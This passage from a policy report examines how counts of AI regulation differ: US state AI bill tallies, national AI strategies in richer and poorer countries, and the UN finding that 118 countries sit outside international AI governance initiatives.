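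| Brennen | not given | 159 | end of year | AI laws, without 37 on data centres |
| Jamison and Palacios Figueroa | more than 1,000 | about 100 | end of year | NCSL's list |
| Transparency Coalition | nearly 600 | 73 | late October | "AI-related" bills |

Different cut-off dates explain only part of the gap between these counts. The New York University centre had counted 121 new AI laws by 1 July 2025, while Dawson and colleagues had counted 22 four days earlier. They listed 53 bills on intimate images and child abuse material, none of them as signed, although MultiState found 65 new deepfake laws by November. Their list was probably narrower, and they may have been slow to record governors' signatures.

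The cut-off date affects claims about who regulates. In September the Consumer Federation of America (2025), using a very inclusive database, found that 62% of the 219 AI bills signed into law came from states that Trump had won, and California ranked twelfth. But California's governor signs many bills in the autumn, and Stanford HAI's count for the full year puts the state first, with 20 laws. Gluck and colleagues similarly found that Republicans had sponsored nearly three-quarters of the bills enacted earlier in the year, but only 41% after they added California's late batch.

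Counting proposals instead of laws also changes which state looks most active. Across the five most common topics, Jamison and Palacios Figueroa found that New York considered 76 bills and passed few of them, while Texas considered 41 and passed more than a quarter.

The 9% in the table comes from Gluck and colleagues, who called a bill "enacted" once both chambers had passed it. Governors had signed only 11 of those 20 bills when the report came out. Of the other nine, New York's and five of California's became law, but California's governor vetoed one on children's chatbots, according to Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). The remaining two don't appear in MultiState's list of enacted laws. The 20 also leave out laws that deal only with government use of AI, while the total of 210 includes about 50 bills with no duties for industry. Dividing the 17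 bills that seem to have become law by the 160 comparable bills gives 11%.

### From a thousand bills to about a dozen laws

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, looked into the "1,000 bills" in 2025 and broke the figure down. Adler's estimates were that roughly 40% of the bills were not really about AI, that about 90% of the rest put no specific requirements on AI developers, and that about 80% of state bills never become law. Starting from 1,000 bills:

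- 1,000 × 0.6 = 600 bills are about AI
- 600 × 0.1 = 60 of those put specific duties on developers
- 60 × 0.2 = 12 of those become law

Adler gave the three percentages but did not present the resulting 12 laws as a finding. The first two percentages can be multiplied directly because the 90% already refers to bills about AI. The last step assumes that a bill with duties for developers is as likely to pass as any other bill. Companies lobby hardest against such bills, so they may fail more often. If they passed at half the usual rate, six laws would remain.

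MultiState's data allow a rough check. On its wide list, 12% of bills passed, and at that rate Adler's 60 bills would produce about seven laws. MultiState also counts 26 laws that bind companies and places ten of them under headings for developers. A fair estimate for 2025 is therefore six to twelve new state laws with real duties for developers, although deciding what counts as "specific duties" takes judgement at every step. Adler's own headline claim was that no more than 40 or so proposals a year are likely to matter for the development of the most advanced models.

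Some officials who favour light regulation have made similar estimates. The Consumer Federation of America cites Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, as saying that only a few dozen of the thousand or so bills were substantive regulation.

Even the number of bills aimed at business is uncertain. Gluck and colleagues classified 295 of the 1,033 bills on NCSL's list as putting obligations on industry and 685 as not, which leaves 53 unexplained. An NCSL analyst quoted by PYMNTS, a trade publication, put the number aimed at the private sector at about 450. IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, gives NCSL's 2025 figure as 589. The counts may differ because they come from different months, or because a bill can concern companies without requiring anything of them.

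### Which laws bind companies

MultiState sorted its 136 laws by whom they affect. The largest group, 65 laws, restricts deepfakes, mostly by punishing people who make or spread them. Another 19 set rules only for government bodies, and 26 contain no mandate, such as a Mississippi law on a study task force. The remaining 26, or 19%, impose duties on private developers or deployers (businesses that use someone else's AI system). MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* gives year-end figures of 1,208 bills introduced and 144 enacted. Of the 144 enacted, 28 have private-sector mandates, which is still about 19%.

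The count of 26 may be slightly low. MultiState mentions a Texas law, SB 441, that requires AI apps and websites to remove sexual deepfakes within 72 hours of a reasonable request. This is clearly a duty on companies, but the law is not on the list.

Deciding which laws to list takes a lot of judgement. MultiState and the Future of Privacy Forum both try to identify new laws that matter to companies, but of the 31 laws that appear on either list, only 12 appear on both, leaving out bills that seem never to have become law. The published rules explain some of the differences. The Forum's list, by Gluck and colleagues, excludes housing, education and laws that merely extend a date, so it omits New York's law on rent-setting software, Colorado's on facial recognition in schools, and Utah's extension of its AI Policy Act. It is harder to see why it also omits laws in Maryland, Nebraska and Texas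 that restrict the use of AI to refuse medical treatment claims. MultiState omits a Connecticut privacy law that requires impact assessments for some automated decisions.

Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, found that 33 (12%) of 276 state AI laws enacted from 2023 to 2025 contained rules specific to developers or deployers, and that only 12 states had passed such rules. The memo comes from the Institute for Family Studies, an advocacy body that wants states to stay free to protect children from AI products, so a low count helps its case.

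Hayden's count also looks too low given one of its own sources, MultiState, which counted 26 laws from 13 states in 2025 alone. Hayden must have used a stricter test or missed some laws. But Hayden mentions a Rhode Island body for AI in genomics, which Stanford HAI's phrase search missed or excluded.

### Montana's Right to Compute Act

In April 2025 Montana's governor signed SB 212, the first state "right to compute" law. It protects the right of people and businesses to own and use computing resources, including AI tools, for lawful purposes. A government body in Montana, such as a town, that wants to restrict that use must show that the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This wording resembles the strictest test American courts apply to laws limiting constitutional rights, and many rules that a legislature could otherwise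 justify as reasonable would fail it.

The act's main purpose is therefore to limit regulation, yet most counts of AI regulation include it. Stanford HAI lists it among the year's most prominent state AI laws. MultiState's definition of "AI-related" expressly includes right-to-compute laws, but the act is not among the 26 laws it counts as having duties for companies. Gluck and colleagues do include it among their 20, with some reason, since the act also requires operators of AI-controlled critical infrastructure to write a risk management policy, though a plan prepared for federal rules meets this requirement.

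Anyone sorting laws by direction would have to list this law twice. Hayden classifies it as economic development and reports that critics see it as support for the technology industry's efforts to avoid rules, while supporters hope it will attract high-tech business.

Montana's is the clearest case of a counted law that loosens control, but there are others. Utah's SB 226, also among the 20, narrowed a duty to disclose the use of AI to high-risk conversations, such as those about money, law or medicine. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was the first broad state law on discrimination by automated systems. Legislators passed another law in 2025 to postpone it from February to 30 June 2026, then repealed and replaced it in May 2026, according to LexBlog (2026). A tracker of every enacted text would list three Colorado laws in three years, although the original never took effect.

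### How the large figure reached Congress

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into the "One Big Beautiful Bill", a large tax and spending act. Supporters argued that differing state rules would burden companies that operate nationally. R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* made that argument and noted that legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in five months, the vast majority in the states. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium.

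A week later, the law firm Goodwin told clients that the ban would have stopped "more than 1,000 AI regulatory bills", which its *Federal AI Moratorium Out, State AI Regulation Gold Rush In* (2025) called a "legislative tsunami". This is wrong because it counts all the bills as regulatory. By the Future of Privacy Forum's coding, about 70% of the NCSL bills put no obligation on industry, and a ban on state regulation of AI would not obviously have affected a bill to fund a university course or set up a committee.

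A second attempt in Congress also failed. President Trump's order of 11 December 2025 set up the task force to challenge state AI laws in court, told the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered too burdensome, and tied some federal funding to states' restraint in regulating AI. The order exempted several subjects, including child safety and data-centre infrastructure, so it never targeted a sizeable share of the laws that trackers count. Of Hayden's 276 laws, 26 concern AI-made child abuse material.

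The White House followed in March 2026 with a framework asking Congress for a single "minimally burdensome" standard that would override state rules. Hayden reports that David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, defended the policy by citing 1,200 state bills and "fifty states going in fifty different directions". His figure is close to MultiState's total of 1,208 for 2025, which includes task forces, budgets and every bill that failed.

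In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill to override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It was narrower than the moratorium. According to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), it covered state laws "related to AI development". If that phrase refers to laws that impose duties on developers, the relevant number for 2025 is closer to MultiState's ten laws than to its 136.

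Whether the federal government could override state AI laws was still in dispute in late November. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has contested every federal attempt since the December order and argues that no president or agency can erase these laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is right about executive orders, because overriding a state statute normally takes a valid federal law or a court ruling.

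### Why a low count may still understate the burden

Opponents of state rules have better arguments than the number of bills. One is that proposals are costly even before they pass, because companies that train or sell AI have to guess which bills will pass and in what form. Connecticut's SB 2, for example, began as a broad bill on high-risk AI, was little more than a transparency bill by the time it left the state senate, and then failed. Companies that prepared for Colorado's original act spent two years getting ready for duties that never applied. The 80% of bills that fail, by Adler's figure, also cost businesses something, though nobody seems to have measured how much.

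The other argument is that a few strict laws in large states can matter more than a hundred minor ones. California and New York now require developers of the most advanced models to adopt safety frameworks, assess critical risks and report serious incidents. These developers are national companies that can hardly avoid either state, so the two laws have most of the effect of a federal statute. Illinois legislators passed a similar bill in 2026 that adds yearly audits by outside firms. Duball and White (2026) suggested in *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line* that it might be the strictest of the three.

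Engine, a group that lobbies for startups, makes a related complaint in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). It says the main problem is inconsistency, because a company with users in a dozen states can face a dozen sets of obligations. Counting laws can't confirm or refute this, since it depends on whether the laws differ in ways that one product cannot satisfy. Adler made the same point from the other side of the debate, asking critics to name the contradictions instead of quoting the number of bills.

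The chatbot notice laws in New York, Maine and Utah differ but don't conflict. New York requires operators of AI companions to tell users that they are talking to a machine at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. Maine requires a clear notice but doesn't specify when. Utah requires mental health chatbots to give notice before use and whenever the user asks. A company could comply with all three by following the strictest timing everywhere and answering honestly when asked, though a small firm would still have to pay someone to work this out.

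Differing definitions are a harder problem. In their 2025 texts, California's and New York's laws on advanced models shared a computing-power threshold but added different financial tests. California's test was yearly revenue above 500 million dollars, while New York's was 100 million dollars spent on computing, so a developer could be covered by one law but not the other. The states also define "chatbot" quite differently.

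Hayden sees an emerging consensus in the same laws, because states keep returning to transparency, child safety and human control. But states can agree on these topics and still require a dozen different forms. Researchers could learn more about how far the laws agree by comparing their texts. The ACLU (2026), working with Brown University, has begun doing this with computational methods on 1,804 state and federal bills.

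### The 2026 sessions

Counts for 2026 already differ. On 20 March the Free State Foundation (2026), a free-market think tank, used NCSL's tracker to report more than 800 bills in 44 states and Washington, D.C., and presented the volume as a sign that legislators were acting before they understood the technology. MultiState counted 1,561 bills in 45 states in the same month, according to a summary in Longterm Wiki. Most states run two-year sessions, so a bill from 2025 can still be pending in 2026, and whoever runs a tracker has to decide whether to count it again.

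By 1 July 2026 Brennen counted 109 new AI laws in 29 states, down from 121 in 39 states by the same date in 2025. Brennen suggests that federal pressure may have reduced the number of states passing AI laws, but legislative calendars also explain part of the drop. According to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, the legislatures of Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota meet in regular session only in odd-numbered years. All four states passed AI laws in 2025, and they account for four of the ten missing states.

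States whose legislatures met in only one of the two years could also account for the fall in new laws. Stanford HAI, which uses its own counting rule, credits Texas alone with 12 AI laws in 2025, and the total fell by 12. Among states that met in both years, the number of new laws may not have fallen. Brennen also found no clear link between passing AI laws and either party control or the amount of broadband money at stake. Ten of the states without a new law, including California, were still in session in July.

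The content of the laws changed more than their number. Broad laws against algorithmic discrimination nearly disappeared, with Colorado's retreat the main example, while laws on companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, spread. Two states passed companion chatbot laws in 2025, and 14 passed them or something similar in the first half of 2026, eight under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control. Most build on the California and New York versions, but they differ on whether companies must verify users' ages and let parents supervise. A company that sells such a chatbot nationwide therefore had more differing state laws to follow, even though the total number of new AI laws was falling that year.

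## National strategies and the gap between richer and poorer countries

American states have passed hundreds of statutes that might count as AI regulation, but legislatures in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America have passed few AI laws or none. Researchers who compare poorer countries with richer ones therefore mostly count national AI strategies. Only the widest of the five definitions treats a strategy as AI regulation, so whether poorer countries seem to be catching up depends heavily on whether strategies count.

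Three datasets are relevant to whether the gap between richer and poorer countries is closing. The OECD's Policy Navigator is a large collection of government initiatives. Stanford's AI Index maps national strategies with data from Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, and supports the view that the gap is closing. The Global Index on Responsible AI, from a South African think tank, supports the opposite view. The conclusions of the AI Index and the Global Index differ more because of which facts are treated as important than because the facts conflict.

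### What the OECD lists

The OECD has kept a public database of AI initiatives since 2019, now redesigned as the Policy Navigator. It holds more than 1,300 initiatives from over 80 jurisdictions and international organisations, according to *Introducing the OECD.AI Policy Navigator*. OECD analysts submit entries, as do national contact points reporting for their governments.

An entry in the *Global AI Initiatives Navigator (GAIIN)* (2025) can record an initiative's category, type, status and start year, and whether it is binding. The category "Regulations, guidelines and standards" includes both statutes and voluntary guidelines, so users need the binding field to separate them. The Navigator has its own entry in the category for intergovernmental initiatives, which describes it as an active, non-binding initiative that began in 2019.

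Much of the rest is not regulation either. Of the 20 entries on the main page of *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator* in late 2026, 11 were software that governments or international bodies use, such as a Turkish system that marks exam answers and a British app that summarises meetings. The others were three sets of guidelines, two strategies, two advisory bodies, a programme for companies, and a municipal ordinance from Escobar, Argentina. Only the ordinance is clearly binding, and it mainly concerns the municipality's use of AI.

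This breadth helps officials learn what other governments are doing with AI, which is the Navigator's purpose, but it means the total of 1,300 can't be used to measure regulation. The Navigator covers fewer than half of the world's countries, so it can't show how many have no AI policy. A country with few entries may have done little, or its contact point may have had little time to report what it did.

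The economics consultancy Oxera (2026) filtered the Navigator for regulation in Britain and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The first edition of its *A map of AI policies in the EEA and UK* left out event listings, communication platforms and community-driven initiatives. The June 2026 edition also drops six expired policies and adds some that the Navigator lacked. It sorts the resulting list into statutes, executive rules, guidance on implementing a law or policy, and voluntary principles and codes. Guidance is the largest group, with 12 texts from the EU and ten from Britain. National legislation is the smallest, because few European countries have AI laws of their own beyond the EU's AI Act.

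Soft law therefore makes up most of the texts counted even in one of the richest and most regulated parts of the world. But two countries with the same proportion of soft law can offer people very different protection. A guideline in Germany often explains duties that the AI Act or data protection law already imposes, while in a country without such laws people have only the guideline.

### Why most new strategies come from poorer countries

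Stanford HAI reports that more than half of the national AI strategies adopted in 2024 came from emerging economies, and that strategies are spreading fastest among countries that had no formal AI policy five years earlier. It treats the data as evidence of intent, warning that they record what governments have published and not whether they have carried it out.

Even for strategies alone, the finding is weaker evidence that poorer countries are catching up than it sounds. Most rich countries published their first strategy years ago, so poorer countries' share of new strategies can rise even if they publish no more than before. *Government AI Readiness Index* (2024), an earlier edition of the Oxford Insights index, had already found that fewer countries were publishing strategies, mainly because high-income countries had slowed down, and that low and lower-middle-income countries accounted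 for half of the new or upcoming ones.

Suppose 36 of 40 rich countries and 40 of 150 poorer ones have a strategy. The next year, two rich countries and six poorer ones publish their first. Poorer countries account for 75% of the new strategies, but the gap widens slightly, because their coverage rises from 27% to 31% while that of rich countries rises from 90% to 95%. The International Monetary Fund classes about four-fifths of the world's economies as emerging or developing. If Stanford HAI uses the term in a similar way, "more than half" could be less than these countries' proportional share.

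The year Nigeria adopted its AI strategy is also uncertain. The Tashkent Times, summarising the Oxford Insights index for 2024, lists Nigeria among the countries that formalised their AI plans that year. Ozibo (2025), in *Nigeria launches National AI Strategy to drive AI development and productivity*, reported the launch in April 2025. The Navigator's entry, *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (NAIS)* (2026), gives September 2025 as the publication date. Nigeria's national AI centre, NCAIR, seems to count from a drafting workshop in April 2024, since its *NAIS @ 2 Years Impact Story Ecosystem Compilation* (2026) marked the second anniversary in April 2026.

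Few countries adopt a national AI strategy in any year, so the dates assigned to strategies can change the result. If seven of 12 adopters were emerging economies, moving two of the seven to the next year would lower the share from 58% to 50%, and "more than half" would no longer be true.

Unlike the map, the index behind the strategy data is meant to measure how well governments can harness AI to benefit the public. The latest edition, which Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) wrote for Oxford Insights, ranks 195 governments using 69 indicators. It deliberately credits soft law as well as legislation, on the grounds that governments can reach similar goals by either route. That is reasonable for an index of readiness, but a high score doesn't mean that a country has enforceable rules. Egypt, for example, scored 100 out of 100 for policy capacity, according to Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks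 first in Africa for government AI readiness*, but 41.26 overall on the Global Index on Responsible AI.

Iida and colleagues also include Brazil among countries with "existing AI laws", although its comprehensive bill has not passed. They are more cautious about strategies, noting that many governments still have no dedicated AI funding.

### The Global Index on Responsible AI

The Global Center on AI Governance released the second edition of its index in Cape Town on 8 July 2026, according to Financial Nigeria. This edition covers 135 countries from November 2023 to September 2025. The Center hired one local expert in each country to collect the evidence, so some differences between countries may reflect differences between the experts.

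GIRAI's *Oportunidades y riesgos relacionados con la IA* (2026), a set of slides on the index, explains the score, which covers 17 policy topics such as children's rights, safety and public procurement. On each topic, a country earns points for government initiatives and for frameworks, meaning laws, policies, strategies or guidance. The score also reflects the work of civil society groups and "enabling conditions" such as the rule of law, and the Center deducts points for government uses of AI that it considers unacceptable. The slides do not say whether a binding law earns more points than a voluntary guideline.

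The average score is about 35 out of 100, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*. The Center found evidence of implementation in 55% of the cases where a framework was active, and in 45% of cases in the Global South, a loose term for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The test is not very demanding, because a budget, a programme or a consultation can count as implementation. But governments that publish little may do more than an outside expert can document, which could make poorer countries look worse than they are.

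The Center's figures on topics support both sides of the argument.

| Average per country | Global South | Global North |
|---|---|---|
| Topics covered, first edition | 2.5 | 8.2 |
| Topics covered, second edition | 4.7 | 11.1 |
| Growth | 88% | 35% |
| Topics gained | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| Share of cases that are non-binding | 78% | 42% |
| Topics with non-binding frameworks | about 3.7 | about 4.7 |
| Topics with binding frameworks | about 1.0 | about 6.4 |

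The last two rows are the second edition's topics multiplied by the non-binding and binding shares. The Global South's topic count grew more than twice as fast in percentage terms, but it started so far behind that the gap between the groups widened from 5.7 topics to 6.4. The Global South is only about one topic behind in soft law but more than five behind in binding law, so most of the gap is in enforceable rules.

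The Center also reports that Global South countries account for 203 of 306 new cases, or 66%. This figure has the same weakness as Stanford HAI's "more than half". The average score is 27 in the Global South, 55 in the Global North and about 35 overall, which implies that roughly 70% of the countries are in the Global South. These countries therefore gained slightly less than their proportional share of the new cases.

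The binding shares depend on what is counted. The Center counts each topic in each country as one "case". If it credits the AI Act to every EU member, as high European scores suggest, and the Act covers ten topics, that one law supplies 270 binding cases. The Act would count once in Oxera's map. When the Center counts recent texts worldwide instead of cases, 164 of 215 (76%) are non-binding.

Even within this one index, the size of the governance gap depends on the measure, so a campaigner and a minister could cite different figures and both be accurate. About 23% of the countries have no framework on any topic, 46% have no national AI policy or equivalent, and 82% do not require disclosure of the algorithmic systems that government uses.

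The country scores are an unreliable guide to binding law. China had four sets of binding AI measures in force by the end of the period and scored 43.58, while Nigeria scored 45.93 without an AI statute. South Korea, which had passed its AI Basic Act but not yet brought it into force, scored 47.69, less than Costa Rica. These results make sense for a human rights index that also measures democracy and the strength of civil society, but they would mislead a company trying to find out where the law is strictest.

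### Nigeria and Costa Rica in the three datasets

| Dataset | Nigeria | Costa Rica |
|---|---|---|
| OECD Navigator | Four entries on its country page, none a binding rule | A 2024 strategy and at least two bills |
| AI Index and Oxford Insights | Among the countries with a new strategy; 70th of 195 for readiness | Among the countries with a new strategy; outside the top 50 for readiness |
| Global Index on Responsible AI | 45.93, first in Africa | 52.3, fifth in Latin America and the Caribbean |

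*AI initiatives from Nigeria* lists four entries: the strategy, a trust of experts and ministers to guide investment, a training scheme supported by Google, and a discussion group that Microsoft and the United Nations Development Programme set up. The contact point added the strategy in April 2026, a year after its launch. Nigeria does much better on the Global Index, ranking 38th of 135 countries according to *Nigeria Tops Africa on Responsible AI Governance Index* (Whitehead, 2026).

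None of these results reveals much about the law that already binds AI companies in Nigeria. Buza and Taha (2026), in *Nigeria's AI Governance Approach*, confirm that the country has no AI statute and that its strategy is non-binding. They also list several binding rules that reach AI:

- The Data Protection Act 2023 gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions, with human intervention and a chance to contest the result.
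- A directive under that Act, in effect since September 2025, tells organisations to test AI tools before deployment, monitor them afterwards, and stop using any whose risks they cannot reduce enough.
- The central bank will require financial institutions to use automated systems against money laundering from March 2028, and to have independent experts check the AI models in them every year for accuracy and bias.
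- Federal bodies need approval from the national IT agency to buy AI systems worth 10 million naira or more.

A Nigerian refused a loan by software alone therefore has a legal remedy much like the one in Britain, but a list of rules cannot show how often people use it.

Costa Rica has the opposite problem, since a careless reader of the Navigator could credit it with laws it doesn't have. The entry *Law for the Responsible Promotion of Artificial Intelligence in Costa Rica (23919)* (2026) covers a bill that legislators proposed in October 2023. Another entry, *Ley Para la Implementación de Sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial (IA)*, has the type "Law/legislation/act" and the status "Proposed or under development". Anyone who filters by type and ignores status would count that bill as a statute.

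Costa Rica also shows how much it matters how countries are grouped. Stanford HAI mentions it when describing the spread of AI strategies among emerging economies, and most definitions of the Global South include Latin America. But Costa Rica belongs to the OECD, and the World Bank reclassified it as high-income in 2025. Its strategy could count as evidence that poorer countries are catching up, or as one more strategy from a rich country.

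### Whether a strategy is a first step

Supporters of national strategies argue that a government has to decide what it wants from AI and which ministry is responsible before it can write sensible rules. Both countries' plans fit this argument. Nigeria's strategy proposes an independent regulator and a national framework for managing AI risks. Costa Rica's strategy aims to develop regulatory frameworks, according to the Navigator's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (NAIS)* (2025). The science ministry, MICITT, set out how it would carry out the strategy in *Plan de Acción Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2025), and the plan's first line of action is to propose an ethical and legal framework for AI.

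The argument against relying on strategies is that they let a government appear to have acted. In the first edition of its index, the Global Center on AI Governance (2024) found that 39% of countries had national AI strategies, most of which were unenforceable. By the second edition, 54% had a national AI policy or equivalent. Counting strategies would suggest rapid progress, although most of the growth in poorer countries was in soft law. In Africa, only 21% of the 170 cases are legally enforceable, or about 36 across 39 countries. The rest are mostly strategies, guidance and draft policies.

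Which side is right depends mainly on whether a strategy makes binding protection more likely later. The order of events in these two countries gives the first-step argument little support. Legislators in Costa Rica introduced their bill in 2023, the year before the strategy. Nigeria's Data Protection Act also dates from 2023, and a bill for an AI regulator reached the House of Representatives in October 2024, six months before the strategy's launch. A strategy might still help a bill to pass, however.

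Richer countries have had more time to act on their strategies, with mixed results. Canada published one of the first national strategies in 2017 and still has no comprehensive AI statute nine years later, while South Korea has both a strategy and a statute.

Strategies lead to action, but often not the kind that protects people. The Global Center on AI Governance found evidence of implementation for 66% of African frameworks on labour and skills, compared with 20% of those on ethics and sustainability. Most of the highlights that NCAIR published for the strategy's second anniversary are also training schemes, which it says reached more than 700,000 Nigerians. The strategy may not deserve credit for all of these schemes, because the government launched one of the largest in November 2023, before any of the strategy's possible dates. The schemes are valuable in a country short of AI specialists,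 and they included a course on AI governance for the data protection regulator, but training gives no remedy to people whom an algorithm has treated unfairly.

Existing data could be used to test the argument that a national strategy is a first step toward binding rules. Oxford Insights has the year each country published its strategy, so a researcher could match countries that had one by 2020 with similar countries that did not, and compare how many in each group have since adopted binding rules. If the early publishers are no more likely to have done so, a new strategy is poor evidence that protection will follow.

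## The UN finding that 118 countries are outside AI governance initiatives

The most widely quoted figure about poorer countries and AI measures membership in international initiatives, not the adoption of national strategies. It comes from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts that the UN Secretary-General convened in October 2023. The group examined seven non-UN initiatives and found that 118 countries, "primarily in the global South", were party to none. Seven countries were party to all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

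### The seven initiatives

| Initiative | Year | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | 2019 | OECD members and other countries that chose to adhere |
| G20 AI principles | 2019 | Members of the G20 |
| Drafting group for the Council of Europe's AI treaty | 2022–24 | The organisation's 46 members, the EU and 11 other states |
| Ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, a group that sponsors policy research | 2022 | Members of the partnership |
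| G7 ministers' statement | 2023 | The seven G7 countries and the EU |
| Bletchley Declaration, from a summit in Britain on AI safety | 2023 | 28 countries, including China, and the EU |
| Seoul ministerial declaration, from the following summit | 2024 | 27 countries and the EU |

The Advisory Body wanted to show who takes part when governments discuss AI outside the UN. It counted seven initiatives, which it described as prominent and interregional, meaning that each has members from more than one part of the world. It left out regional bodies, such as the African Union, and three UN texts, which it named in a footnote. A country counted as a party only if it had endorsed an initiative itself, so belonging to the European Union or the African Union was not enough. Six of the seven are voluntary principles or statements, so being a party mostly means that a government has endorsed a text.

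The finding that seven countries were party to all seven initiatives is less informative than it looks, because the sample includes a G7 statement and the G7 has only seven members. Two other countries were party to six of the initiatives, and the one they missed must be the G7 statement. Without that statement in the sample, nine countries would have been party to every initiative.

The figure of 118 depends much less on any single initiative. Another 21 countries were party to exactly one, so removing one initiative could raise it to 139 at most. Many of the 21 probably qualified through the Council of Europe's drafting group, which included very small states such as Andorra and San Marino.

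The countries outside included 48 of the 54 in the UN's African group, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. Only one of the 23 Eastern European countries was outside, and none of the 29 in the group of Western European and other states. The count gives every country equal weight. The 118 countries are 61% of UN members but have only about three in ten of the world's people, because China, India, Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria all signed the Bletchley Declaration and so are not among them.

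### Adding the UN's own texts

All 193 countries that were then members of UNESCO supported its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, adopted in November 2021. The three UN members that did not belong to UNESCO at the time, the United States, Israel and Liechtenstein, were each already party to at least one of the seven sampled initiatives. Adding the Recommendation to the sample therefore cuts the number of countries outside every initiative from 118 to zero.

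The General Assembly's texts have the same effect. In March 2024 the Assembly unanimously adopted resolution 78/265 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. A second resolution, on helping countries build their capacity, followed that summer. On 22 September 2024, a few days after the Advisory Body published its report, the Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, which includes commitments on AI.

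A government can count as a supporter of a UN resolution without having done anything, though, because the General Assembly often adopts resolutions without a vote. More than 120 countries co-sponsored resolution 78/265, so roughly 70 would be outside it if only co-sponsors counted as parties. The Advisory Body had some reason to leave these texts out, because counting every country as a supporter doesn't show which ones shaped the content.

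Counting regional texts would have an intermediate effect. The African Union endorsed a continental AI strategy in July 2024. If that strategy counted for every member, the 48 African countries on the list would come off it, leaving 70 countries outside.

### Counting only binding treaties

The strictest rule would count only binding treaties written specifically for AI. The only one open to countries around the world is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. It opened for signature on 5 September 2024 and commits its parties to keeping the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

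In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, 20 countries and the EU. Albania was the latest, in June. Only the EU had ratified the treaty, on 15 May 2026. According to the Council of Europe, the treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification does not count towards those three. Even if the other four ratifications arrived in December 2026, the treaty would not take effect until 1 April 2027.

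No country is yet bound by an AI treaty in force, so a rule that counts only such treaties puts all 193 UN members outside AI governance initiatives. Less strict versions of the rule give other totals.

| A country counts if it | Inside | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| is party to at least one of the seven sampled initiatives | 75 | 118 |
| is party to one of the seven or adopted UNESCO's Recommendation | 193 | 0 |
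| has signed the Framework Convention | 20 | 173 |
| has signed it or belongs to the EU | 47 | 146 |
| is bound by an AI-specific treaty in force | 0 | 193 |
| is bound by any treaty that may apply to AI | 193 | 0 |

The last row is the international equivalent of counting older law. The Advisory Body listed 27 instruments from the UN and related organisations that may apply to AI, 23 of them binding. Every UN member except the United States has ratified one of these, the Convention on the Rights of the Child, and the United States is bound by another, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The Advisory Body noted that somebody still has to interpret these treaties for AI. It also listed 29 documents specifically about AI, none of them binding.

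Companies' duties will differ between the countries that ratify the Framework Convention. Each party must address the risks from private companies' use of AI, but it can either apply the treaty's obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second. The EU declared that it will meet its obligations for companies through the AI Act, so its ratification probably adds little to what companies there must already do.

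### Who gets to write the rules

The figure of 118 is a good measure of who takes part when small groups of governments make the rules. Participation matters because early texts tend to spread. For example, one of the main families of legal definitions of AI comes from the OECD recommendation that contains the AI Principles. Countries that later adopt such a definition have to accept wording that others chose.

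The negotiation of the Framework Convention is a clear case of exclusion. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* reports that five of the 11 non-member states that took part were Latin American and none was African. Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the responsible committee only in 2025, after the text was final. They can sign the treaty once it is in force, but they had no part in writing it.

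The Advisory Body argued that this also affects the agenda. It said that the major initiatives rarely cover some subjects that matter to particular regions, such as access to computing power, the governance of training data and the use of AI in armed conflict. It accepted that selective groups are "understandable at an early stage", when governments are still experimenting, but argued that wide participation becomes more important as the rules mature.

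Some researchers see more value in the small groups. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* argues that consolidating international AI governance would be premature, and that the current mix of decentralised efforts best suits such a fast-changing technology. That is a reasonable case against a single world regulator, but these groups mainly benefit their members, so it does little for countries that belong to none of them.

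The figure is also a rough measure of influence. It counts a host government that drafts a summit declaration the same as a guest that signs it, and the countries that wrote the OECD's principles the same as those that adhered years later. The 75 countries counted as inside therefore include many that had little say in the initiatives they joined.

### How the figure loses its sample

The first reports were accurate. Global Issues' *‘Irrefutable’ need for global regulation of AI* (2024) described "seven prominent non-UN AI initiatives" and said that 118 countries were parties to none of them. Later reports left out that the count covered only these seven initiatives. UN Geneva's *AI's $4.8 trillion future* (April 2025), summarising a report from the UN's trade and development body, said that 118 countries were "missing from global AI governance discussions altogether". That cannot be right,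 because all of them belong to the General Assembly, which had by then adopted the Global Digital Compact and two resolutions on AI.

AZERTAC, the Azerbaijani state news agency, shortened the claim further in its headline, *118 countries remain excluded from AI governance*. The Pen PK's *UN Moves to Close Dangerous Void in AI Governance* reported that 118 countries were "not part of any international AI governance initiatives" while covering a UN meeting on AI governance that all 193 member states attended.

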